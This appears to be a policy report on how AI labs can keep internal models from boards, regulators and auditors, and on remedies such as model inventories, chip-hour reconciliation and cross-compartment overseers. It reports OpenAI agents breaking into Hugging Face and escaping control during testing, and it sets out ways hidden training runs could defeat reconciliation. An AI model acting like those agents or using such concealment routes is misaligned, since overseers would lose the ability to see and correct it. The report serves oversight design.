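Christiano had earlier been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would choose a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority, and would receive advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. In that description, Anthropic did not mention a right to see unreleased models or a list of projects.

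The safety framework Anthropic published in October 2024 required executives who decided that a model needed no stronger safeguards to share that decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. They also had to share the report on the model's capabilities and any feedback from inside and outside the company, which should help directors and trustees notice disagreement among the staff. But the requirement covered only models that Anthropic had formally assessed, and a hidden project would presumably avoid assessment. Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026.

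The table sets out what each body at the two companies is entitled to under published agreements, company descriptions and general law.

| Recipient | Information it can expect or demand | Right to see unreleased models | Right to a full project list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of OpenAI's safety committee | What the company's board regularly gets, plus anything else it gets on safety and security | None published for the chair alone | None published |
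| OpenAI's nonprofit | Research, models and staff it reasonably needs | Apparently, on request | None published |
| Anthropic's directors | Company records, under Delaware law | None published beyond that law | None published |
| Anthropic's trust | Notice of certain major actions | None published | None published |

Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so Delaware's inspection right doesn't cover them. If they suspected the company was hiding a project, they could ask one of their appointees on the board to request the records, or replace directors who refused.

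## What regulators can be kept from knowing

Regulators mostly have to rely on what the law requires a company to report, whereas a director can demand the company's records. Many AI rules take effect only when a company releases a model, so a lab that keeps a powerful model for its own use may have little to report.

### What outsiders learn from a release

Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it. Users complain about it, researchers publish what they got it to do, and competitors measure it against their own models. A regulator can learn from this without the developer's help. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only inside a company produces no such evidence. Outsiders have to rely on what the company chooses to tell them.

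Companies sometimes publish a model's work without releasing the model. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Mathematicians could check the proofs, but they couldn't find out whether the model was also good at breaking into computer systems.

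### How far behind the public is

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that the public was three to nine months behind the labs' internal models. The known cases roughly fit, with one exception. GPT-4 spent about six months inside OpenAI. The August 2026 model on the chart that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published was still unreleased on December 4, at least three months later. The exception is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced six weeks after it began using an early version.

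These figures probably understate the delay, because they come from models that labs released or chose to mention. If a lab never releases or mentions a model, nobody outside it can measure how long the model has been in use.

Even six weeks of internal use can matter when a regulator receives company reports every three months, as California's does. If the six weeks start at a random point in a 13-week reporting cycle, the chance that a report comes due during them is 6/13, or about 46%. More often than not, the company would announce the model before its next report was due. A model used internally for six months would be in use on two reporting dates, though the company might not have to name it in either report.

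### Three gaps in the rules

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues warned that there might be little time left to regulate labs' internal use of AI, because labs had growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. They worried that a lab might unknowingly hand its research to a model with hidden goals, or that a company might gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone noticed.

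They also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could be read to include more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. A few months later, California's SB 53 defined deploying a model more narrowly, as making it available to a third party, and regulated internal use through separate provisions.

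Kwon and Casper found three gaps when they examined SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, and a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

The rules don't make clear when internal use counts. A model that writes training code for its successor is doing a job for the company and is also part of an experiment. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, companies are expected to review a model's risks before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Suppose an executive has 1,500 AI agents working around the clock. They might use a tiny share of the company's chips but work 252,000 hours a week, the same as 6,300 people working full time. The company could defend calling that extensive or not extensive.

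Another gap is that companies assess a model only at particular moments. They have to keep public products fairly stable for customers, but they can retrain an internal model and connect it to new tools every day. If each day's changes improved some ability by 1% (an invented figure), the ability would be about 2.4 times as strong after 90 days. Companies largely decide for themselves which changes are big enough to report, and each daily change might be too small to qualify.

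The last gap is that regulators can't independently find out which internal models exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. The federal bill shows this problem best because it would give regulators the strongest powers. The Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would first have to know that the developer had a model the bill covered, which is the sort of thing they would need those powers to discover. The bill would also ban companies that don't comply from deploying their models, but this would not affect a model that never left the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the bill's rules for years without detection unless an employee reported it or the company released the model.

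They trace the gaps to laws written for ordinary products, which a company develops, finishes and then sells. Some industries face scrutiny much earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit detailed trial plans before they test a new drug on people.

AI models can harm outsiders before release, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. Internal models also often have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems than public ones. These risks weaken the case for treating internal models more leniently, though that case has some merit. A company knows its own staff better than it knows its customers, and a rule that covered every experiment would burden harmless research. Kwon and Casper also accept that companies have legitimate secrets, which could leak from a regulator's files.

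### What each set of rules requires

The table lists the main duties that could tell someone outside a lab's management about an unreleased model.

| Rules | Models covered | What the company must provide | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
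| RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027 | Nearly the same, if connected to New York | Registration every two years; similar summaries; critical incidents within 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, in force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Strictest duties above 10^25 operations | Notice within two weeks; detailed reports on models placed on the market | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
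| White House Accord, signed in September 2026 | Frontier models | Reports from internal teams and outside auditors | A committee of the company's own board | None |

### California

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to provide a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an archived copy of the law). It doesn't require them to list those models or say how many there are, so one summary could cover three unreleased models without naming any of them. If a developer never assessed a model, it would have no assessment to summarize, although it might then be violating its own safety framework, which SB 53 obliges it to follow.

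Few officials will read the summaries, because the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a "specific need to know". The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 expressly allows state officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. Lawmakers deciding whether to strengthen SB 53 might therefore never see the best evidence about how it is working.

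A more basic problem is that SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model only if its training compute exceeds a threshold. By Anthropic's count, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below that threshold, even though the law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. An unreleased model trained with the same amount of compute would be outside the quarterly summaries and the duty to report incidents, though Anthropic could include such models voluntarily. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which models are covered.

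The incident rules are narrow too. They cover catastrophic harm, thefts of model weights or losses of control that injure or kill someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed its role anyway. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would have covered the break-in, but they wouldn't make a company disclose a sealed model that had caused no trouble.

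### New York

The RAISE Act copies most of SB 53's duties on internal use, including the quarterly summaries. Its main addition is that a large developer must register with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. Registration solves part of the problem with the federal bill, because officials will know which companies the law covers. Kwon and Casper note that registration doesn't reveal which models those companies use internally or how capable those models are.

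New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it may not cover a model that a company trains and uses entirely in California. Companies must report critical incidents to New York within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither state has a way to check whether a company's summaries match what is happening inside the company.

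### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the category with the strictest duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will. Labs plan their computing in advance, so the notice could be due before training ends. Of the requirements in the four sets of rules, this one comes closest to making a lab reveal that an unreleased model exists.

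It is less clear whether the duty covers a model the lab never intends to sell. The act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models placed on the EU market, and a model used only by the developer's staff doesn't obviously qualify. Kwon and Casper argue that the act can still cover such models. It applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and recital 97, part of the act's explanatory introduction, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system in service. A lab usually does this when it connects a model to tools and company data. Under the recital, some models used for purely internal processes are exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

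A lab could also argue that its model falls under the act's exemption for systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that speeding up the development of commercial models shouldn't qualify, and they add that the key boundaries are untested. The act covers systems put into service in the EU, so a model that only employees in San Francisco use might be outside it even if the company sells other models in Europe.

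The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But a company must submit a detailed report with evaluation results only when it places a model on the market. For purely internal models, according to Kwon and Casper, regulators mainly get the company's safety framework, a "high-level description" of its procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their argument from recital 97, since a model that counts as placed on the market should need the detailed report too. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a lab can defend the reading that requires less disclosure.

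### Voluntary promises in Washington

The federal government relies on companies to cooperate. Newsday reports that an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 lets the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release, if the developers agree. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the order doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models. The government might never examine a model that a lab doesn't plan to release.

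The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader because its monitoring also applies to models that aren't on sale. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed it with Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during both training and deployment, have an internal team verify that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. But the Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

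The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with administration officials on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that they promised that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for putting controls in place. By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for those controls are due, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

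How much an auditor discovers depends on what the company lets it see. An auditor asked to check the controls on ten models could check them all thoroughly and never learn of an eleventh. No published deadline covers giving the auditor or the government a list of models, and the board committee that receives the audit may not have such a list either.

California is also preparing for more outside audits. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September that set criteria for independent AI verification organizations and require a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029. These should make it easier to tell whether an auditor is qualified. But they cover audits of compliance with state law, so if the law doesn't require a company to disclose a model, an auditor may have no reason to object when the company leaves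 it out.

### When silence is legal and when it isn't

Suppose a sealed team at a lab has a model that can break into well-defended networks, and the lab uses it only in California. If training took 8 × 10^25 operations, the model is below SB 53's threshold, so the lab can leave it out of its summaries without breaking that law. Even a regulator who knew everything about the model could do nothing about the omission under SB 53 unless the law were changed.

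If training took 2 × 10^26 operations, SB 53 covers the model. Suppose the lab's compliance staff tell the state that its internal models pose little catastrophic risk, which is true of every model they know about. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements but exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith. The staff may well have acted in good faith, because nobody told them about the sealed model, but an executive who knew about it and let the report go out did not act in good faith. A court would have to decide whose knowledge counts. Compartments make it easier for a company to send a misleading report without the writer lying.

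A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. METR could tell that Anthropic's public statement about its research speedup was more confident than its private one, but only because Anthropic gave it both. California's regulators get summaries without the underlying data, so they would have little chance of noticing a similar difference.

The lab might instead assess the sealed model, find a serious danger and leave the assessment out of its summary. That would be a breach, but the Office of Emergency Services has no list of models to compare the summary with. It would probably find out only through a leak, an accident, a later release or an employee willing to report the omission under SB 53's whistleblower protections.

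Breaches involving public models are much easier to spot. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, the group could see that the models had been released and look for the assessments.

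The penalties add little pressure. At the annualized revenue of $65 billion reported for Anthropic in July 2026, a company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If a lab left a model out of four quarterly summaries and a court counted each omission as a violation, the maximum fine would be $4 million. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected fine would be at most $400,000. The European maximum for a company of that size would be nearly $2 billion, which is a deterrent if the Commission can find the violation. Kwon and Casper also suggest holding executives personally liable for knowingly misrepresenting internal models, which might work better than a fine the company can easily afford. They acknowledge that any penalty depends on someone discovering the offence.

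Regulators can struggle to get answers even when they know what to ask about. After the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and in November 2026 he sued the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its agents' attack only when Hugging Face told it. A court has yet to rule on these allegations.

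## Complete inventories of a lab's models

A model inventory lists every model a lab has trained, is training or is using, including those it never plans to release. An auditor needs this list to check whether a company's report leaves out a model. Scheduling logs, storage records and test reports already contain most of the information, but different departments hold them.

### What an entry should record

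The table shows an entry for an invented model.

| Field | Example entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and parent | X-17, made by training X-12 further; fingerprint of the weights | Whether the stored file is the model described |
| Chip time | 3.5 million chip-hours, June 3 to July 2 | Whether registered projects account for all the chips in use |
| Owner | Head of network defense research | Who has to answer questions about it |
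| Users | 40 engineers, 600 AI agents | Whether its use has spread |
| Evaluations | Hacking tests on the June 28 version; no biology tests | What nobody has tested |
| Safeguards | Filters on for staff, off for one contractor | Who can use it without protection |
| Status | In internal use since July 6 | Whether use began before testing ended |

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the file of weights. Any further training changes the code, so a model that someone has secretly given extra training no longer matches its entry in the inventory, even if its name is the same.

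A model's inventory entry has to list safeguards separately for each group of users. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that contractor chats had run without its bioweapon filters for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An entry that listed the filters only as "on" would have missed those chats.

Product names don't reliably show which model is running. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model. It also explains that when Fable 5's filters detect someone using it for hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over the work.

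Test results should also be recorded with the version of the model tested. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, experts tested an earlier saved version, without safeguards, for knowledge of biological weapons because such testing takes a long time. Anthropic then relied on quicker automated tests to show that the earlier version was about as capable as the final one. The shortcut is reasonable, but readers can judge it only if the record shows which version the experts tested.

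### When one model becomes two

A team that saves its model every six hours during a 29-day training run ends up with 116 copies. An inventory that listed each copy separately would soon have thousands of entries that nobody read. But a single entry for the whole run could leave out a version that someone had taken halfway through and trained to do something else.

American bank regulators faced a similar problem with the models banks use to price loans and estimate losses. Under their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, a variation counted as a separate model if it needed its own validation, and the bank had to cross-reference it with related versions. The same test would work for AI. A version should have its own entry when people can no longer learn what they need to know about it from earlier test results.

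A lab could keep one entry for each training run and add another whenever a saved version gets users outside the team that trained it, loses a safeguard, or receives more than a set amount of further training. This limit should apply to the total training since the last evaluation. If the limit were 1% of the computation in the original run, a team that added 0.1% a day would need a new entry and new tests after ten days, even though no single day's change looked important.

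Training away a model's refusals can take very little computation, so a limit based on computation alone would not be enough. The lab also needs the rule about lost safeguards, which applies however much computation the change took.

### Anthropic's eight categories

The closest published example of a complete inventory is probably Appendix 7.9 of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In it, Anthropic "inventories the AI models we serve, externally and internally", but mostly lists them in groups. Three of the eight categories are single models on general sale (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5), and the other five cover the remaining models.

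| Category | What Anthropic disclosed | Tests for dangerous goals |
|---|---|---|
| Older commercial models | All less capable than Opus 4.6; a separate list names them | Varies |
| Claude Gov, for national security customers | Users need at least a Secret clearance; Anthropic does not monitor use | One version tested, "others unknown" |
| Other fine-tuned models, adapted by Anthropic or customers | Limited use; the most capable are built on Haiku 4.5 | Not evaluated |
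| Internal models | Used for research and narrow tasks such as producing training data; none more capable than Opus 4.6 | Only the most relevant one discussed |
| Small models for narrow purposes | Used for tasks such as detecting misuse | Not evaluated |

Anthropic justifies the grouping by saying that many of these models pose little risk whatever their goals, because they are weak or rarely used. This is convincing for a small program that sorts messages into harmful and harmless, but less so for Claude Gov, which refuses fewer requests related to national security and whose users Anthropic can't observe. The appendix at least made that gap public.

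Nobody could use the appendix to find a missing model, because it doesn't give the number of internal models, their owners or the chip time they took. It also covers only models that Anthropic serves, meaning models someone can use, so it excludes models still in training.

Anthropic's later report, from August, described two internal models separately, as Model 1 and Model 2. The blog thezvi shows why separate descriptions are more useful than a group entry. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a broad index of abilities, about a month's progress, but on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Describing the internal models as "somewhat more capable" than public ones would have hidden the second result.

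But two descriptions are not a complete list. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions" it doesn't intend to release, including Model 2, but didn't say how many there are (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

Labs document their public models much more fully than their internal ones. Anthropic (2026) summarizes the abilities, safety tests and safeguards of its Claude models one at a time on its Transparency Hub. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish documents about individual models when they release them. These documents can be excellent, but they don't show what other models the company has. In 2025, a leaked key made 52 internal xAI models accessible, which suggests how much a list of releases can leave out.

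### How quickly a list goes out of date

According to Anthropic (2026), the version of its safety policy that introduced risk reports took effect on February 24, 2026. That same day, Anthropic gave its staff the first early version of Claude Mythos Preview, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Mythos Preview was far more capable than Opus 4.6, so the February report's statement that no internal model surpassed Opus 4.6 could have been true when Anthropic wrote it but become false within days.

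Anthropic published the date itself, in the model's system card on April 7, so the delay isn't evidence of concealment. On the same day it released *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which supplemented the February report and covered only this model. But for six weeks, anyone relying on the public list would have been wrong about the company's strongest model. When METR reviewed the February report as it stood on April 27, Anthropic staff had been using Mythos Preview for two months.

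Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each report now describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic doesn't promise completeness about anything later. Reports come out every three to six months, so a model that entered internal use the day after a coverage date could wait about seven months to appear in one.

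Anthropic must report faster on the most worrying models. It has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than any it has already analyzed. The 30 days start with that determination, not with the model's first use. If a sealed team never told the risk staff about its model, the staff couldn't make the determination.

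The policy doesn't require a complete list. Its risk reports must cover every public model, but an internal model only if Anthropic decides that its risks significantly exceed those in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model doing large-scale research without human involvement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* quotes a similar limit from the February version. Anthropic's April system card described risk reports more broadly, as covering all its models at the time of publication.

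A list kept inside the company could be much more up to date. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by people or models. Such records could keep an inventory current to the hour. But the roadmap doesn't define "critical", and Anthropic describes its goals as public goals rather than hard commitments.

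### What banks can teach AI labs

Banks have kept model inventories for years. SR 11-7 told them to record models in use, under development or recently retired, and to put someone in charge of a firm-wide list. Including models under development matters for AI labs too, because a dangerous model may do most of its work before anyone considers it finished.

Regulators relaxed the guidance on April 17, 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes inventories as "common industry practice" and explains what makes one effective, but sets no enforceable standard. Regulators won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or broken laws. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model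 Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the new guidance is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the old guidance applied to all banks.

The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A frontier lab therefore can't simply adopt the current banking rules, even as a voluntary standard. It could still copy one sensible provision. A bank may give unimportant models little scrutiny, but it should identify them and watch for changes that would make them important. A lab could likewise list every model and save its expensive tests for the strongest.

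The guidance contains no figures on how complete banks' inventories are, and completeness is hard to measure. An examiner who finds an unlisted model knows that the list is incomplete, but not how many other models are missing. The examiner can estimate completeness by searching for models without using the list. If 45 of 50 models found this way are on the list, it is perhaps 90% complete. This estimate will be too high if the unlisted models are harder to find than the listed ones, for example because someone is hiding them.

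The banks' experience shows that large companies can run inventories, but not that the inventories catch everything. AI labs have one advantage over banks. Training a frontier model takes many chips, and a lab can count the hours those chips run, whereas an analyst can build a bank model on an ordinary laptop.

### Checking the list against the chips

Compute reconciliation means comparing the chip time a lab used with the chip time its registered projects claim:

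unexplained chip-hours = metered chip-hours − chip-hours claimed by registered projects

The claims have to cover everything legitimate, including customers' questions, failed experiments, and chips that are idle or under repair, and anything they don't cover needs an explanation.

A lab with a million chips has 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month (1,000,000 × 24 × 30). Suppose someone uses 69 million of them for an unregistered training run of 10^26 operations, and registered work accounts for the other 651 million. A perfect meter would then show 69 million unexplained chip-hours, or 9.6% of the total.

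Suppose the meter can be wrong by up to 2% in either direction, or about 14 million chip-hours. A month without the secret run could then leave up to 14 million hours unexplained, but a month with it would leave at least 55 million, so the lab could easily tell them apart. If the error can reach 5%, a month without the run could leave as many as 36 million hours unexplained, and a month with it as few as 33 million. The two ranges begin to overlap at an error of 4.8%, and at 9.6% the error can cancel out the run entirely.

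The table gives both limits for smaller projects, each lasting 29 days.

| Unregistered project | Chip-hours | Error at which it can pass for an honest month | Error that can hide it completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, 10^26 operations | 69 million | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| New model, 10^25 operations | 6.9 million | 0.48% | 0.96% |
| Further training on 5,000 chips | 3.5 million | 0.24% | 0.48% |
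| 1,500 AI agents, one chip each | 1 million | 0.07% | 0.14% |

A computer can time a job to the second, so the larger errors will probably come from the claims. If staff's estimate of idle time could be off by 5% of the month's total, the effect is the same as a 5% error in the meter.

Whether the lab notices a run also depends on the period and place it checks. Over a year, the same fleet has about 8.8 billion chip-hours, so an error of only 0.4% would be enough to hide the largest run in the table. Checking each building separately makes the run easier to detect. In a data center with 200,000 chips, it would use 48% of the building's chip-hours for the month, and the lab could detect it even with an error of 20%. This works less well if software spreads the job over several sites.

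A lab can also make registration hard to forget by having its scheduler reject any job above a certain size that lacks an inventory number. A disorganized team would then have to register before starting, and a team with something to hide would have to lie, which is riskier than simply not registering.

### Where reconciliation fails

Lying on the form is the simplest way to defeat the calculation. A project that needs 80 million chip-hours could claim 149 million and give the other 69 million to the secret run. The remainder would then be zero because every hour would be attributed to a project.

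A reviewer could catch this with spot checks, by picking chip-hours at random from the month's log and asking each project to show what it did with them, using saved files and test results as proof. Since the secret run used 9.6% of the hours, 30 random picks would have a 95% chance of including some of its hours. The same chance of finding the 1,500 agents would take more than 2,000 picks. The reviewer would still have to recognize a false explanation, which takes expertise and access to the project's files.

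The meter would also miss chips that an executive rented through a separate account or that a partner company lent. These chips would appear in neither the metered total nor the claims, so the lab would need to compare the metered total with its invoices and leases, and with the number of chips its suppliers report providing. Borrowed chips might leave no invoice. Supplier reports may also become less useful as Anthropic builds up its own data centers, because a lab that runs its own machines may have only its own count to rely on.

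Reconciliation is least likely to catch small projects and the secret use of a registered model, because their chip-hours could pass as ordinary internal research. The lab would have to search the usage log for these instead.

The log must also identify the right model. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began attaching digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, the text fragments that go into and come out of its models. The signatures have already helped catch one harmless error. Anthropic built the system to protect the integrity of that traffic. A similar system could show that a model answering under the name X-12 was really an unregistered successor, but not what the model's user was trying to achieve.

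### Whether the list helps spies

Labs compartmentalize partly so that no single theft reveals everything, but a complete inventory puts much of the separated information in one place. A spy who copied it would learn which model was worth stealing, who was responsible for it and which safeguards were off. The inventory could also show a competitor how much computing power each line of research received. A thief could still steal the same facts if they were spread across logs, invoices and test reports, but collecting them would take more work and give security staff more chances to notice.

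A lab can reduce this danger by splitting the inventory into an index and sealed details. The index would list each model's code, its parent's code, its chip-hours, its status and whether the required tests were complete. The owner's name, the training method, the full test results and the location of the weights would stay in the project's compartment. Someone with only the index could add up the chip-hours and spot overdue tests without learning how any model works.

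Anthropic has already published something like this. Readers of its August report learned that Model 2 existed, that staff used it heavily, and roughly how it compared with Mythos 5, but they couldn't tell from the name how Anthropic had made it. The company evidently thought competitors could do little harm with that information. It also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so it doesn't restrict every detailed account of its models to a few executives.

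Even with codes, an entry with 69 million chip-hours obviously belongs to a major model, and a chain of parents and children shows which line of research the lab keeps returning to. The lab could replace exact figures with ranges in most copies of the index and give the exact figures only to the person doing the reconciliation. Rounding every entry would be a mistake, because the small errors would add up and could hide a project.

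A thief who got only the index would still have to break into another system to steal the weights or methods. For a lab with hundreds of models, the theft of the index would do little harm compared with having nobody who can tell whether the list of dangerous models is complete. Each entry's sealed details need their own lock, because one password for all of them would recreate the single point of failure that the compartments were meant to remove. Someone outside the project must still be able to open each entry, since a coded entry marked "tests complete" doesn't show whether the model passed.

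## Overseers cleared to see every compartment

A cross-compartment overseer is a person who may enter every compartment to check the work but doesn't run it. An inventory can show that a sealed project has finished its tests, but someone has to open the entry to find out whether the model passed. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began giving outside evaluators more access to their internal work, which is a step towards the overseer role.

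### What an overseer would do

Suppose a manager opens a compartment for a model that searches for software flaws. As soon as the permission system creates the access list, it sends the overseer a notice with the project's codename, purpose, manager and members. She sees that the project has an inventory number but nobody from the safety staff is on the list. She has herself read in, asks for the test results, and learns that nobody has tested how well the model can break into networks. She can't give the team orders, so she gives the manager a week to arrange the tests and tells the directors if he doesn't.

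The overseer does not help run the project, because she would then be judging her own decisions. This also limits what she has to know. She needs the test results and the list of users, but rarely the training recipe.

Worried employees could also go to the overseer. An engineer in a sealed project who wondered whether the safety staff knew about the project's model could ask without breaking any access rule or taking a document out of the building, because the overseer is cleared for the same compartment.

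### Appointment, refusal and discovery

An overseer will find it hard to report on a chief executive who can dismiss her. A committee of directors who don't work for the company could instead appoint her for a fixed term, and give written reasons if it removed her early. She would report to that committee. If she thought its members were part of the problem, she would need someone else to report to, such as a regulator.

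Leaders will sometimes have a decent reason to delay her entry to a compartment, such as an investigation into a suspected spy that might involve her. A workable rule would let them do so for a few days, with automatic notice to the committee. Similarly, the secretary of defense can stop some inquiries by the Pentagon's inspector general but has to tell Congress.

The overseer also needs instructions for when she finds a project that isn't in the inventory. She should have its logs preserved before she asks anyone about it, because a manager who is hiding something could delete them, and preserving them does no harm if the manager is innocent. She should then tell the committee within a day or so and let it decide whether the project may continue. Most unregistered projects will probably be ones that somebody forgot to register. If she announced each one publicly, she would give away real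 secrets and soon lose the staff's cooperation.

Whether she should be able to halt work herself is harder to decide. A training run can cause harm before a committee meets, but someone who can stop projects is partly running them, and managers would have more reason to hide things from her. As a compromise, she could order a pause of two or three days that lapses unless the committee extends it.

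### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that this access had begun with METR. The company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), six METR staff received company hardware and a place to work, and they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

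"Employee-like" access means less in a company with many compartments. In the hypothetical lab with 20 compartments, an ordinary employee could see two. The comparison with the risk assessment team is more useful, because that team's job covers the whole company. But if executives kept a project from the risk assessors, METR's staff could have all the access they were promised and still not hear of it.

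METR's first long assessment at Anthropic, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, gives an idea of what such access can yield. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took roughly two and a half full-time employees. METR's staff conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed the company's figures on training compute, headcount, benchmarks and AI use. A large hidden project would probably show up in the compute and headcount figures, although METR was using them to answer a different question.

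This was much more than METR had received before. Its 2025 review relied on written answers, interviews with key employees and documents that Anthropic chose to share (METR, 2025). Even in October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report, because METR had agreed to the review before the new terms. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't ask for any redactions.

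Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analyses, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. In the assessment of research speed, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the conclusions depended on the missing evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

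A sealed project's existence is also non-public information. If METR found one, a redaction right this broad would let Anthropic remove any mention of it from the published report, and readers might learn only that something important was missing. An overseer therefore needs to be able to give her full findings to someone with power over the company, even if the public version omits some of them.

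### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman made a similar promise of employee-level access on September 12. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations, each of which works within an agreed scope.

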